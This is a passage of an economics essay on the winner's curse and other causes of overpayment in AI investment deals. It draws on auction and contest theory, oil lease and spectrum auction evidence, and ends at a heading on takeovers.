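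Grogan argues that supplier-investors had no incentive to keep developers' valuations down, and that later investors treated each inflated price as a starting point. The incentive is plausible, but the price history does not show that the suppliers overpaid. Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic was reportedly worth $60.6 billion by February 2026. Grogan objects that this figure came from Amazon's own valuation models, but Anthropic's public offering in November valued the company at about four times the $380 billion of its February funding round. Those later prices could also be too high, but they are hard to reconcile with Amazon having overpaid at the start.

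A fund that buys at the same price as a supplier is in a weaker position, because it pays for a benefit it will not receive. The fund should not treat the supplier's willingness to pay as an independent estimate of the shares' value. If the fund gets shares that the supplier turned down at that price, it has more reason to worry, since the supplier had an additional motive to buy and may know more about how much computing the developer's customers use.

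### When winning is good news

The correction is upward instead of downward when bidders want opposite things to be true of the asset, a case Echenique and Ho call "winner's bliss". In their example, an oil company and a gas company bid on an offshore tract that may contain oil or gas. Evidence of oil is good news for the oil company and bad news for the gas company.

The effect is easy to calculate in an AI example that uses their assumptions about signals. Suppose a start-up's software is equally likely to suit technical approach A or approach B, and is useless to anyone working on the other. A company that uses A investigates and becomes 80% confident that the software suits A. A rival does its own research, each bids more the more confident it is, and the company wins. The company can then infer that the rival was less than 80% confident that the software suited the rival's own approach.

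If the rival uses B, its lack of confidence in B is evidence for A, and the winner's confidence in A should rise to about 86%. If the rival also uses A, its doubts are evidence against A, and the winner's confidence should fall to about 73%. *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (2026) reports the same reversal in a first-price auction with two bidders. A company that ignores winner's bliss bids too little, so it loses some auctions it should have won.

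Echenique and Ho also compared the two situations from the seller's side. With opposed bidders, the asset is worth more on average to whoever wins it, but the seller gets a smaller share of that value. Open bidding also loses its usual advantage with opposed bidders, because an ascending auction raises no more on average than a second-price auction when signals are affiliated.

Bets on rival technical approaches fit this model only if the bidders would use the asset differently, as with a chip design that works with only one bidder's models. Disagreement about which approach will succeed is not enough. Suppose two funds bid for shares in a developer that uses approach A, and one is much more confident in A than the other. The shares would pay either fund the same amount, so the more confident fund faces the ordinary winner's curse.

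Many AI purchases probably combine the two cases. Two developers might want a start-up's engineers for incompatible systems, while both depend on the same forecast of demand for AI. Echenique and Ho expect most real markets to be mixed like this, though they model only pure opposition. The winner would have to lower its estimate of demand and raise its estimate of fit, so its overall valuation could rise or fall.

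### Signs an outsider can observe

Resale prices are the most direct evidence. If a buyer could resell an asset for about what it paid, other people evidently valued it about as highly. A much lower resale price is ambiguous, because the buyer may have overpaid or may have had a use for the asset that nobody else shared. An outsider can distinguish the two by checking whether the promised private benefit appeared, for example whether the start-up's customers moved to the buyer's model. The resale has to come soon after the purchase, because a price three years later mostly reflects what has happened since.

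This works better for shares and transferable chip time than for a start-up that the buyer has absorbed into its own business. Nobody can resell a researcher, but the offers researchers get when they next change jobs give some indication.

The spread of bids is useful only alongside information about the bidders. Suppose the offers for a coding start-up are $6 billion, $7 billion, $8 billion and $15 billion. If the highest comes from the only bidder with a rival coding product, private value could explain much of the gap. If all four come from funds with similar plans, optimism is the more likely explanation. If bidders revised their valuations after learning what others would pay, that also suggests the value was at least partly common.

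Outsiders rarely see the losing offers for a private company, but they can often find out who was interested and what those bidders already sell. If the losers planned to use the asset in the same way as the winner and had at least as much to gain from it, the winner's higher price probably came from a higher estimate. Outsiders also need to compare the bidders' existing stakes and supply contracts, since either can make a bidder pay more without being more optimistic.

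## How to tell the winner's curse from other causes of overpayment

Even when every bidder is after the same value, the winner can pay too much for reasons unrelated to what winning reveals, and only some of those reasons involve a mistake. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, notes that AI investment is running far ahead of AI revenue, but argues that this is not necessarily irrational. Critics of the AI boom cite this gap more often than any other warning sign, but it is little help in identifying the cause, because it could result from a race between well-informed companies, a bubble, a reckless manager or a sensible bet that has not yet paid off.

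### A contest for a few dominant positions

In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, but in a contest all the competitors spend money and only some win a prize. A company that builds data centres in the hope of becoming one of two or three dominant AI developers does not get its money back if it comes fourth.

The standard model is a lottery contest, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose five firms compete for a prize that they all know to be worth $1 trillion. If one firm spends x and all five together spend X, its expected profit is

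$1tn × x/X − x

In equilibrium, each of n equal firms spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize. With five firms and a $1 trillion prize, that comes to $160 billion each, or $800 billion in total. No firm gains by changing its spending. If one firm spent another $1 billion, its chance of winning would rise from 160/800 to 161/801, or by about a tenth of a percentage point. That increase is worth about $1 billion, which only just covers the extra spending.

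The winner makes $840 billion and the other four lose $160 billion each. All five would do better if they agreed to spend $80 billion each, because each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning. But any firm could then raise its expected winnings by about $2 billion by spending $1 billion more. The firms overspend because each ignores the damage it does to its rivals' chances, not because any of them has misjudged the prize.

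As the number of firms rises from two to ten, total spending rises from $500 billion to $900 billion, while each firm's spending falls from $250 billion to $90 billion. In the lottery contest, the best amount for a firm to spend depends on what its rivals spend. If the other four firms spend $810 billion between them, the fifth should spend only $90 billion, and if they spend $1 trillion or more, it should stay out. Goswami makes a stronger claim, that heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm, which in game theory means the best choice whatever its rivals do.

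Spending can go higher in an all-pay auction, where the firm that spends the most is certain to win and the others still pay. If all five spent $160 billion, any of them could take the prize by spending slightly more, so no firm can safely spend a predictable amount. In equilibrium, each firm chooses its spending at random between nothing and $1 trillion. Each spends $200 billion on average, so expected total spending equals the prize and no firm expects a profit. Competition in AI probably falls somewhere between the two models, since a company that spends more on computing improves its odds of leading but can still lose to a rival with better ideas.

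In both models a firm can always spend nothing, so informed and rational firms never enter a race they expect to lose money on. The industry as a whole may still lose money on a single race. But if firms lost money on average over many such races, the contest alone could not explain the losses, and some firms must have overestimated the prize or their chances of winning it.

A contest can also make a price look like a mistake when it isn't. A start-up that raises a company's chance of winning the $1 trillion prize by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to that company, even if the start-up never sells anything. A contest and a winner's curse can also occur together. If the firms estimate the prize differently, the most optimistic one will tend to spend the most, so it will be the most likely to win a prize smaller than it expected.

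### The BIS model of the AI investment race

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, applied this reasoning to AI in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. It expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined, more than their earnings and free cash flow could support. The BIS thought they might be spending this much partly because they believed only a few companies would dominate the market. It warned that competition could push firms to over-commit, "leaving all firms vulnerable to disappointments in AI payoffs".

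The warning is based on a model in *The AI investment race*, by the BIS economist Rungcharoenkitkul (2026). Firms in the model compete over time for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. Rungcharoenkitkul set the parameters from company accounts and disclosed deals. He estimated that firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount under conservative assumptions, and about three times the efficient amount where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall.

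A simpler calculation than his gives a sense of why demand matters. Suppose five firms sell identical computing capacity and share the industry's revenue in proportion to what they invest. If 10% more investment raises the industry's revenue by about 5%, then in equilibrium the last dollar a firm invests earns it $1, of which 56 cents is new revenue and 44 cents comes from rivals. If demand is more elastic and revenue rises by about 8%, 83 cents is new and only 17 cents comes from rivals. The firms invest 3.2 times the amount that would maximise their joint profit in the less elastic case, and 2.5 times in the more elastic one. (These ratios aren't comparable with Rungcharoenkitkul's, because joint profit leaves out the benefit to customers.)

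Debt makes the over-investment more dangerous. Suppose a firm spends $100 billion on capacity, expects $150 billion in revenue and gets $75 billion. If it used its own money, it loses $25 billion and carries on. If it borrowed $90 billion, the revenue doesn't cover the debt and it may have to sell its equipment. AI hardware is specialised, so the most likely buyers are other AI companies with the same problem, and the price of the equipment falls further. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the losses from such fire sales grow with debt.

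Firms rush to build to get a head start, so they decide how much to spend before they know how productive the technology will be. In the model, this makes a bust more likely, larger booms end in deeper busts, and only a strong productivity gain can keep the boom going. A bust may also leave behind fewer useful assets than in the past. After the telecom crash of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived assets cheaply, but Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that AI chips have too short a useful life for that to happen again.

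Circular financing exposes firms to each other's failures. When a chipmaker buys a stake in a developer that has promised to buy its chips for years, the developer's failure would cost the chipmaker both the stake and the sales. Rungcharoenkitkul's analysis of these links suggests that one failure could spread to other firms, especially if a few companies are central to the network. In Global Finance's *The Circle Game*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial bubbles, says Nvidia and Microsoft could afford to lose their investments. Investors were less sure about Oracle, the software and cloud company, whose shares fell 30% in one quarter amid worries about its five-year commitment to OpenAI.

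In *The AI investment race*, Rungcharoenkitkul models a contest, not a winner's curse. His firms over-invest because they ignore the harm they do to one another, not because they fail to learn from winning. His figure of 1.5 is therefore not an estimate of how much any buyer overpaid for a company or a chip contract. Its listed references cover contests, patent races, fire sales and financial networks, but include no work on the winner's curse.

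The estimate also assumes that firms are racing for a few dominant positions. *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, published by PYMNTS, quotes Rungcharoenkitkul as writing that potential demand for AI is "clearly vast" and could justify a substantial expansion. He raises his concern only "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions". Kshirsagar and Chen think the most likely outcome is that high switching costs keep today's leading coalitions dominant even if better alternatives appear, in which case the dominant positions would be real. If customers can switch easily, such positions may not exist, and firms that spent heavily to win one will have misjudged the market.

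The data are another weakness. The BIS itself complains that companies disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and that the same asset may back more than one loan. The jump from 1.5 to three also shows how much depends on demand for products that are still changing quickly. The annual report used the same model to show that the sector's net surplus could turn negative if AI disappoints, but it defined that surplus as revenue minus investment and debt service. A negative figure would therefore mean that the firms lost money, though their customers could still have gained a great deal.

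### A speculative bubble

In a speculative bubble, people pay more for an asset than they expect it to earn because they hope to sell it for even more. Suppose a share is worth $60 on any reasonable forecast of profits but trades at $100. An investor thinks there is a 70% chance that it will reach $130 within a year and a 30% chance that it will fall to $60. The expected price is $109, so buying looks profitable even though the investor knows the share is overpriced. If those odds are right, the investor has made no mistake. People who still hold the share when new buyers stop arriving lose money, and at least some of them must have been too optimistic about selling in time.

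The winner's curse, unlike a bubble, can occur without any prospect of resale. For example, an oil company can suffer from it by overpaying for a lease that it drills for thirty years. An outsider trying to identify a bubble would look for buyers who plan to sell soon, demand that rises because prices have recently risen, and prices that drop when resale becomes harder. The strongest evidence would be informed investors buying an asset that they privately value below its price.

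The BIS compares AI with the canal, railway and dotcom booms but stops short of calling it a bubble, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. Comparing loans with shares offers some evidence on whether it is one. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, found that private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, charged AI firms an average of 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, and other borrowers 6.1. Lenders apparently saw AI firms as about as risky as other borrowers, while shareholders were pricing in exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future cash flows.

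A third possibility is that AI firms are no likelier than others to default but have much more to gain. A lender gets the same repayment whether a company doubles in size or grows a hundredfold, so AI firms could have very high share prices and still borrow at ordinary interest rates. The comparison also mixes different companies. The average AI loan in the data was $169 million, and the borrowers included cloud and "big data" firms, whereas the largest technology companies account for much of the rise in AI share prices. The gap between share prices and interest rates is a reason to examine share prices more closely, but it can't show that buyers were counting on resale.

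### Overconfident and self-interested managers

An overconfident manager overestimates what he can do with an asset. He might buy a coding start-up for $10 billion because he believes his team can double its sales, when it can't. This differs from the winner's curse because the mistake concerns the private part of the value, and he would make it even if no one else were bidding. Richard Roll's hubris hypothesis applies the idea of overconfidence to takeovers.

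A self-interested manager may know that the price is too high. Suppose he owns 0.1% of his company and buys a start-up for $2 billion more than it is worth to shareholders. His own shares lose $2 million, but if running a larger company raises his pay by $5 million, he gains $3 million overall. A founder who owned 15% of the same company would lose $300 million, so he would make the purchase only if he cared a great deal about something other than money. The Houston geologists who raised their estimates because they wanted to drill had a similar motive, though they were less senior.

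Managers' ownership stakes help to separate overconfidence from self-interest. If managers with large stakes overpay as often as those without, overconfidence is the likelier cause, especially if they also put their own savings into the company. Self-interest is more plausible if overpayment is concentrated in companies where managers own little, boards are weak and there is plenty of spare cash. Both causes should also lead to overpayment in uncontested purchases, which the winner's curse cannot explain.

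Executives' public statements are weaker evidence. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes one company's statement that the risk of underinvesting is "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. A firm in a genuine contest would say that, but so would a manager who simply wanted to run a bigger company.

### Escalation after money is sunk

Escalation means putting more money into a failing project because of what one has already spent. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre and needs another $4 billion to finish it. If the finished building will be worth $6 billion, the company should go ahead, because finishing cuts its loss from $10 billion to $8 billion. If demand has fallen and the building will be worth only $3 billion, it should stop. A manager who finishes it anyway, to avoid admitting that the first $10 billion is gone, loses another $1 billion. The test for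 escalation is therefore whether each new payment made sense when the company approved it, not whether the project lost money overall.

Rivalry can also cause overpayment. In economist Martin Shubik's dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar bill, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Suppose the leading bids are 95 and 90 cents. The person who bid 90 would rather bid a dollar and break even than lose 90 cents. The rival would then rather bid $1.05 and lose 5 cents than lose 95. Bidding can go well past a dollar even though everyone knows what a dollar is worth, so the winner's curse isn't the cause. The mistake, if there is one, was to start bidding without considering how it would end.

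Unlike the winner's curse, which is present from the moment of purchase, escalation builds up afterwards. A change of management can help identify escalation, because a new chief executive has no earlier decision to defend. If new managers regularly cancel projects that their predecessors kept funding on the same forecasts, escalation is a good explanation.

### A small chance of a very large payoff

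An AI developer with a 10% chance of becoming worth $2 trillion and a 90% chance of becoming worthless is worth $200 billion to a buyer who can bear the risk. Someone who buys it for $150 billion makes an average profit of $50 billion, but has a 90% chance of losing the whole investment and looking foolish, even though the purchase wasn't a mistake.

If ten buyers each make a bet like this and the outcomes are independent, there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. It takes 29 purchases to bring the chance that all of them fail below 5%. AI purchases are not independent, because they all rely to some extent on the same demand appearing, so even a long list of failures may amount to only a few separate pieces of evidence.

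Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, treat economy-wide AI investment as a bet on a rare productivity boom. They calculate that the investment implies between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and expected long-term growth of about 7% a year with substantial risk. Investors might have to believe this for the spending to be rational, but the calculation doesn't show that they do believe it or that they are right.

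A buyer can also suffer the winner's curse on a long shot, since the buyer who pays most is often the one with the highest estimate of a small probability. If the true chance in the example is 7%, the developer is worth $140 billion, and the buyer who paid $150 billion loses $10 billion on average. A few dozen outcomes could not reliably distinguish 7% from 10%. It is more informative to check whether the buyer wrote down a probability before bidding, and whether they lowered it to allow for having outbid everyone else. Laboratory bidders overbid much less when the unknown was a probability than when it was a value, but nobody has shown that this carries over to companies.

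Long shots and contests both leave a few rich winners and many losers. But ten independent long shots could all succeed, while in a contest for one dominant position, one firm's success means the others fail.

### What each explanation predicts

The best evidence for a winner's curse is a shortfall that grows with the number of serious rivals and shrinks as buyers become better informed. Better information does not prevent overspending in a contest in the same way, because the five firms in the lottery example know exactly what the prize is worth and still overspend. The predictions in the table are for averages over many purchases, and each row applies only when there is a single cause.

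| Explanation | Winners and losers | Effect of more bidders | Informed buyers | Total return to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | Winners earn too little; losing bidders keep their money | Winners' shortfall grows | Bid less, or drop out | Too low; sellers gain the difference |
| Contest | Winners profit; losers forfeit what they spent | Total spending rises; spending per firm falls | Still spend heavily | Low, but not negative on average |
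| Speculative bubble | Early sellers profit; late holders lose | Prices rise while new buyers arrive | May buy and plan to sell early | Too low once prices fall |
| Overconfidence | Winners miss their own targets; losing bidders keep their money | None needed; occurs with one bidder | Pay less, if they also judge their own abilities correctly | Too low |
| Self-interest | Winning firm's shareholders lose; its managers gain | None needed; occurs with one bidder | Managers overpay knowingly | Too low for shareholders |
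| Escalation | Returns worsen on later spending | None needed, though rivalry can prolong it | New managers stop | Too low on later spending |
| Sound long shot | Most buyers lose everything; a few earn enormous returns | Price may rise, but not above expected value | Also buy | Adequate over many independent bets |

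## What oil leases and spectrum auctions show

Government auctions of oil leases and radio spectrum offer some of the best evidence on the winner's curse outside the laboratory. Governments usually publish who bid and how much, and what the assets were worth becomes fairly clear after a decade or two.

### The oil engineers who named the problem

In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining, an American oil company, won almost every lease it bid for in a government sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Paying for them strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, a geophysicist in its research department, told AAPG Explorer that managers didn't want to repeat the experience, so they asked the researchers for help. At the next sale the researchers cut the bids by about 30%. But the geologists had separately lowered their odds of finding oil, and the geophysicists had shrunk their estimates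 of the deposits, so the combined bids were too low to win any leases.

Capen's colleagues Bill Campbell and Bob Clapp built a computer model that simulated the bidding 20,000 times. The resulting rule was to bid about 30% of the company's own estimate of a lease's value, adjusted for competition and uncertainty. That is far more shading than in the earlier five-bidder example, but oil companies also disagreed far more about value. Thaler notes that the highest serious bid for a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest. The company used the method for more than 30 years, starting in 1967, and Capen recalls one sale in which the method saved about $300 million.

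In their 1971 analysis, Capen, Clapp and Campbell claimed that the whole oil industry had a problem. They wrote that, excluding the years before 1950, investment in the Gulf of Mexico had returned "something less than the local credit union". They also pointed to the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

Large gaps between bids do not show that anyone overpaid. If every company bids 30% of its estimate, the top bid exceeds the next by the same proportion as if every company bid its full estimate. Walls found in *Winner's curse: revisiting bidding challenges in the Gulf of Mexico* that since 2010 winning bids on contested deep-water tracts have averaged slightly more than double the next bid, but for the same reason this does not show that the winners overpaid.

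The company also had a reason to spread the idea. Its head of research called publication "legalized collusion", because if all the oil companies bid less, they would gain at the government's expense. The claim therefore needed to be tested by people who would not benefit from lower bids.

### What the leases earned

Thaler reports 1983 results from Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen, who followed 1,223 Gulf leases that the government issued between 1954 and 1969. Of these, 62% were dry and only 22% made a profit. At a discount rate of 12.5%, the average lease lost $192,128. Winning bids averaged millions of dollars, so even with this loss the leases as a group returned only a little less than 12.5% a year before tax. But no bidder could have foreseen that the price of oil would rise from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, and without that rise the return would have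 been lower.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, removed the windfall by valuing all production at the price on the day of the lease sale. With a discount rate of 5% after inflation, they found that companies made an average profit of $1.63 million per lease on 1,200 leases, in 1972 dollars, before the cost of surveys and preparing bids. A 5% return is low for such a risky business, so whether companies overpaid depends a good deal on the return they needed.

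Some companies did much worse than others. Texaco lost $374 million on 44 leases. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau calculated that if it had won every lease it bid for, at the price it offered, it would still have lost $1.18 million on each. That hypothetical loss can't be explained by Texaco winning mainly the tracts it overestimated most, so it must have been overestimating tracts in general.

They also multiplied all of a company's bids by the same number, left its rivals' bids unchanged, and looked for the multiple that would have earned the company the most. Twelve of the 18 companies and groups would have done better by bidding less. Standard Oil of California could have raised its profit from $196 million to $358 million by cutting its bids by 70%. The consortium that included Capen's company would have done best by cutting its bids by 55%, though many of these sales took place before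 the company adopted its rule. The calculation relies on hindsight, and for some companies the result depended on one or two leases. Still, if luck were the whole explanation, about as many companies should have gained by bidding more as by bidding less, but only five would have gained by bidding more.

Companies lost money on average on previously unexplored tracts that drew seven or more bids. This was the most suspicious result, because bidders who ignored the winner's curse would lose money on such tracts. But careful bidders could lose money on them too, because a company doesn't know how many rivals will bid for a particular tract. If it corrects for the usual number, it will correct too little on tracts that draw many bids and too much on those that draw few, but can still be right on average.

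### Bidding against a better-informed neighbour

Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, studied 114 tracts next to ones where companies had already found oil or gas. The owner of a neighbouring tract had drilling results that its rivals lacked. Neighbours kept about 44% of the value of the tracts they won, compared with 23% for companies on unexplored tracts. Bidders who didn't own a neighbouring tract roughly broke even overall, because their profits when they outbid a neighbour were offset by their losses when no neighbour bid.

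Those losses were not necessarily a mistake. If outsiders had never bid, neighbours could have taken every tract at the minimum price, and an outsider could then have made money by offering slightly more. In equilibrium, outsiders bid just aggressively enough to break even on average, and these outsiders did break even. Judging them only by the tracts that neighbours had passed over would wrongly suggest that they did not know how to bid.

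Better information may explain only part of the neighbours' profit. Many tracts had several neighbouring owners, but fewer than a quarter of those tracts received bids from more than one of them, which suggests that the owners were coordinating.

### Whether the companies shaded enough

The number of bids on a tract leaves out rivals that studied it and decided not to bid. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) instead counts the large companies that had shown interest in the surrounding area. It covers 1,260 unexplored tracts that drew bids between 1954 and 1970, and classifies a tract as highly competitive if more than six large companies were potential bidders.

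To measure how much winning lowered a tract's expected value, they first compared, for each size of bid, the average value of the tracts that large companies won with the average value of all the tracts on which those companies bid that much. At a bid of $1 million, the tracts won were worth about $2 million less among the less competitive tracts and $5 million less among the highly competitive ones. Averaged over all bids, the differences were $2.73 million and $6.13 million, in 1982 dollars. The first figure slightly exceeds the average winning bid on the less competitive tracts, and the second equals 75% of the average winning bid on the highly competitive ones, so a company that ignored this effect would have made an enormous error.

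Most companies did not ignore the winner's curse. Large companies as a group bid less than the tracts they won turned out to be worth, whether the bids were high or low. On the highly competitive tracts, they typically bid about a third of that value. Profits per tract were also about the same at both levels of competition, whereas companies that ignored the curse should have done much worse against more rivals. The data were inconsistent with a model in which companies learned nothing from winning. Texaco was again an exception.

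Across all the tracts, the average winning bid was $6.2 million and the average value to the winner, after drilling costs and royalties, was $10.5 million. The $4.3 million difference overstates bidders' profit, because each bidder spent several hundred thousand dollars studying a tract and had to recover what it spent on the tracts it lost.

Hendricks and colleagues found some overbidding on the less competitive tracts, where companies that bid more than about $1 million tended to overestimate a tract's value. This is the opposite of the laboratory pattern, in which overbidding occurred in larger groups of bidders.

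The test assumes that a tract was worth much the same to every company, which seems reasonable. An exploratory well cost about $1 million, and companies' costs can't have differed by much more than a fraction of that. The winning bid averaged more than $6 million and the second-highest about $3 million, so most of the gap must have come from different estimates of how much oil was there.

The 2003 results are therefore much more favorable to bidders than the 1971 claim. But these companies bid on hundreds of tracts and could check their past estimates against actual production, which are about the best conditions one could hope for in avoiding the winner's curse.

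### When every bidder trusted the same forecast

The oil companies' largest losses came later. In *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding*, Haile, Hendricks and Porter (2010) calculated average profits in 1982 dollars for a wider set of Gulf leases, again using the oil price on the day of the sale.

| Years of sale | Leases sold | Average winning bid | Average profit per lease |
|---|---|---|---|
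| 1954–72 | 1,527 | $9.54m | $1.60m |
| 1980–82 | 578 | $16.93m | −$12.32m |
| 1983–87 | 3,480 | $2.73m | $6.25m |
| 1988–92 | 3,610 | $0.53m | $0.54m |

Between 1980 and 1982, companies lost about $7 billion. Oil prices had risen sharply and bidders expected them to keep rising. Prices fell instead, so the true losses were larger than the table shows.

Competition for each lease weakened, so it does not explain this. In 1980–82, 45% of the tracts that drew bids had only one bidder, up from 36% in 1954–79, and the share with ten or more bidders fell from 7% to 2%. The average gap between the top two bids on contested tracts stayed at 44% of the winning bid. Bidders disagreed about as much as before, but nearly all of them were too optimistic about the price of oil. Because they shared this error, a company could not have protected itself from it by allowing for the winner's curse.

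Buyers could have seen the danger at the time, because the leases would have lost money even if the oil price had stayed where it was on the day of the sale. They needed the price to rise. An outsider can apply the same check to an AI purchase by asking whether it would make money at today's prices and level of demand. A purchase that fails this check may still be a good one, but its success depends on a forecast that everyone may share.

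The recovery after 1983 also came about because the government began offering most of its offshore tracts at every sale. Haile and colleagues report that the average number of bids per tract fell by more than half. Scarcity had helped keep bids high, and once companies could choose from thousands of tracts, they kept much more of the value.

### NextWave and the option to walk away

Spectrum licences let companies use particular radio frequencies, which mobile networks need to carry calls and data. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, sold a set of licences called the C block, reserved for entrepreneurs and small businesses. Winners could pay 10% of their bids in cash and the rest over ten years, at interest rates that the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The FCC v. Powers of the Bankruptcy Courts* describes as below market. NextWave, a new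 company, bid $4.74 billion for 63 of the 493 licences.

The FCC soon sold similar licences at far lower prices, and many C-block winners could not raise the money for their instalments. WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Releases Decision on NextWave Bankruptcy Proceeding* recounts that the three largest winners went bankrupt, first Pocket Communications and GWI, and then NextWave in June 1998, after it had paid about $500 million.

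The payment terms could have produced these bids even if no bidder made a mistake, though the result looks like a winner's curse. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth $2 billion or $8 billion. A buyer that must pay in full should offer no more than the average, $5 billion. Suppose instead that a company with no other assets can pay 10% at once and the rest after it learns the value. If it bids $7 billion, it first pays $700 million. Half the time the licence is worth $8 billion, so the company pays the balance and makes $1 billion. Otherwise it hands back the licence and loses only the $700 million. On average it makes $150 million, despite bidding $2 billion more than the licence's average value.

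The company breaks even at a bid of about $7.3 billion. A 50% down payment lowers the break-even bid to $5.3 billion, and a down payment of 60% or more removes the advantage. The high bid is worthwhile because the lender, which was the government in NextWave's case, bears the loss.

Limiting what a bidder loses by defaulting also affects who wins. The economist Charles Zheng showed in *High Bids and Broke Winners* (2001) that when borrowing is cheap enough, the bidder with the least money of its own can win, because it has the least to lose. Simon Board's *Bidding into the Red* (2007) found that limited liability leads to higher prices and more bankruptcies in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. The seller should prefer the first-price auction if bankruptcy destroys much of the asset's value, but may prefer the second-price auction if the losing bidders can easily buy the asset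 after a default.

In its brief in *NextWave Personal Communications, Inc. v. FCC*, the Department of Justice argued that without strict payment rules, companies could "with impunity" bid more than they expected a licence to earn. By then the FCC had ended its instalment plan and was requiring full payment before it issued a licence.

NextWave's licences later rose in price. In 2001 the FCC resold them for nearly $16 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Hears Arguments in NextWave Licensing Case*, but the courts ruled that it had had no right to cancel them. NextWave eventually collected more than $4 billion by selling licences to other phone companies, according to RCR Wireless News (2008). The price that had ruined it in 1998 would have been a bargain three years later. It is hard to tell from these prices whether NextWave had overestimated the licences' value, but keeping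 the right to walk away was clearly valuable.

### Europe's 3G licences

In 2000 European governments began selling licences for third-generation (3G) networks, which promised internet access on mobile phones. In April Britain raised £22.5 billion from five licences in an auction that Klemperer helped to design. Germany raised €50.8 billion from six in August. Each sale raised more than €600 per inhabitant. Switzerland, where only four bidders remained for four licences, raised about €20 per inhabitant later that year.

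Two of the German winners never launched a 3G service. MobilCom had paid more than €8 billion for its licence and handed it back in 2003 without a refund. A joint venture between Telefónica of Spain and Sonera of Finland gave up in 2002 and later lost its licence. Telefónica wrote off about €4.9 billion on 3G and Sonera about €4.3 billion, mostly because of Germany.

Even so, bad forecasts don't fully explain the German price, which looks more like the result of a contest for market position than of a winner's curse. After the seventh bidder dropped out, the other six could each have had a licence. The two largest operators kept bidding for extra spectrum, which might have forced out another competitor, but eventually settled for the same six-way division at a higher price.

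Klemperer has argued that the prices were in line with what the stock market then expected 3G to earn. John Cable, Andrew Henley and Kevin Holland tested a related idea in *Pot of Gold or Winner's Curse?* (2002), an event study, which looks for unusual share price movements around a particular date. If investors had thought the British winners overpaid, the winners' shares should have fallen relative to the market. The study found little sign of this.

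This is useful evidence against a simple winner's curse, but a modest overpayment would have been hard to detect. Vodafone paid £6 billion when it was worth well over £100 billion, so overpaying by £1 billion should have lowered its share price by less than 1%. An error that investors shared with the bidders also wouldn't show up in share prices. Telecom shares crashed soon afterwards, including those of American companies that had bought no 3G licences, so the most likely explanation for the losses is that almost everyone expected too much, as with the oil leases of 1980–82.

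In a more recent American case, the licences kept their value. The satellite and mobile company EchoStar agreed in August 2025 to sell AT&T two sets of licences for about $23 billion. Its subsidiary Dish had paid about $13.5 billion for them at auctions in 2017 and 2022. That is a return of roughly 9% a year, before the cost of building a network. Dish didn't necessarily get a bargain, because a heavily indebted company can easily pay 9% to borrow. EchoStar was also selling under pressure from the FCC, which had questioned whether it was making proper use of its spectrum.

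### Whether the fees hurt customers

Phone companies warned that expensive licences would mean higher prices and slower networks. In the standard theory, a fee already paid should not affect prices. If £30 a month is the most profitable price for a company that got its licence for nothing, it is also the most profitable price for one that paid £4 billion, because both would lose the same customers by charging more.

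The evidence mostly supports this. Minsoo Park, Sang-Woo Lee and Yong-Jae Choi (2011) compared wealthy countries that had auctioned 3G licences with those that had allocated them in other ways, and found no sign that auctions had raised consumer prices. Carlo Cambini and Nicola Garelli (2017) found no significant relationship between spectrum fees and investment by mobile companies. These comparisons are not conclusive, because governments can charge the most where the market is most promising, which could hide some of the harm from high fees. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, has published studies linking high spectrum costs to worse service, though its members would gain from lower fees.

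In an experiment by Theo Offerman and Jan Potters (2006), competing sellers charged higher prices if they had bought the right to enter the market at auction than if they had received it for free. A monopolist charged the same either way. Offerman and Potters suggested that competitors who had paid to enter were more willing to risk trying to collude. A fee can also matter if a company borrows to pay it and then can't raise money to build, as happened to several C-block winners.

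### Features that went with overpayment

In these sales, the number of bidders predicted overpayment less well than theory suggests. Experienced oil companies bid reasonably well in crowded auctions, and their worst years came when there were fewer bidders per tract. A high price against many rivals is a reason to look closely at a deal, but on its own it is weak evidence of a mistake.

Dependence on a shared forecast and a buyer with little of its own money at stake were better warning signs. For a buyer that can walk away, the important figures are its upfront payment and what else the seller could claim if it defaulted. A high bid from such a buyer is weak evidence of what the asset is worth, so other bidders should not treat it as a sign that their own estimates are too low.

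Slow feedback made mistakes harder to correct. Capen complained that it took oil companies five to ten years to learn how a lease had turned out, and by then the managers responsible had often moved on or been promoted. Texaco kept overbidding despite years of experience. The buyers of 3G licences had even less to learn from, since nobody had yet run a 3G business in Europe. A company bidding for an AI developer is more like those buyers than like an oil company with hundreds of old leases to study.

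## What takeovers show

Company takeovers resemble AI deals more closely than oil leases do, because the parties usually negotiate in private and the buyer absorbs what it buys. But it is harder to tell whether the buyer in a takeover paid too much, because there is no oil output to measure afterwards. Researchers mostly have to infer it from share prices.

### What a premium measures

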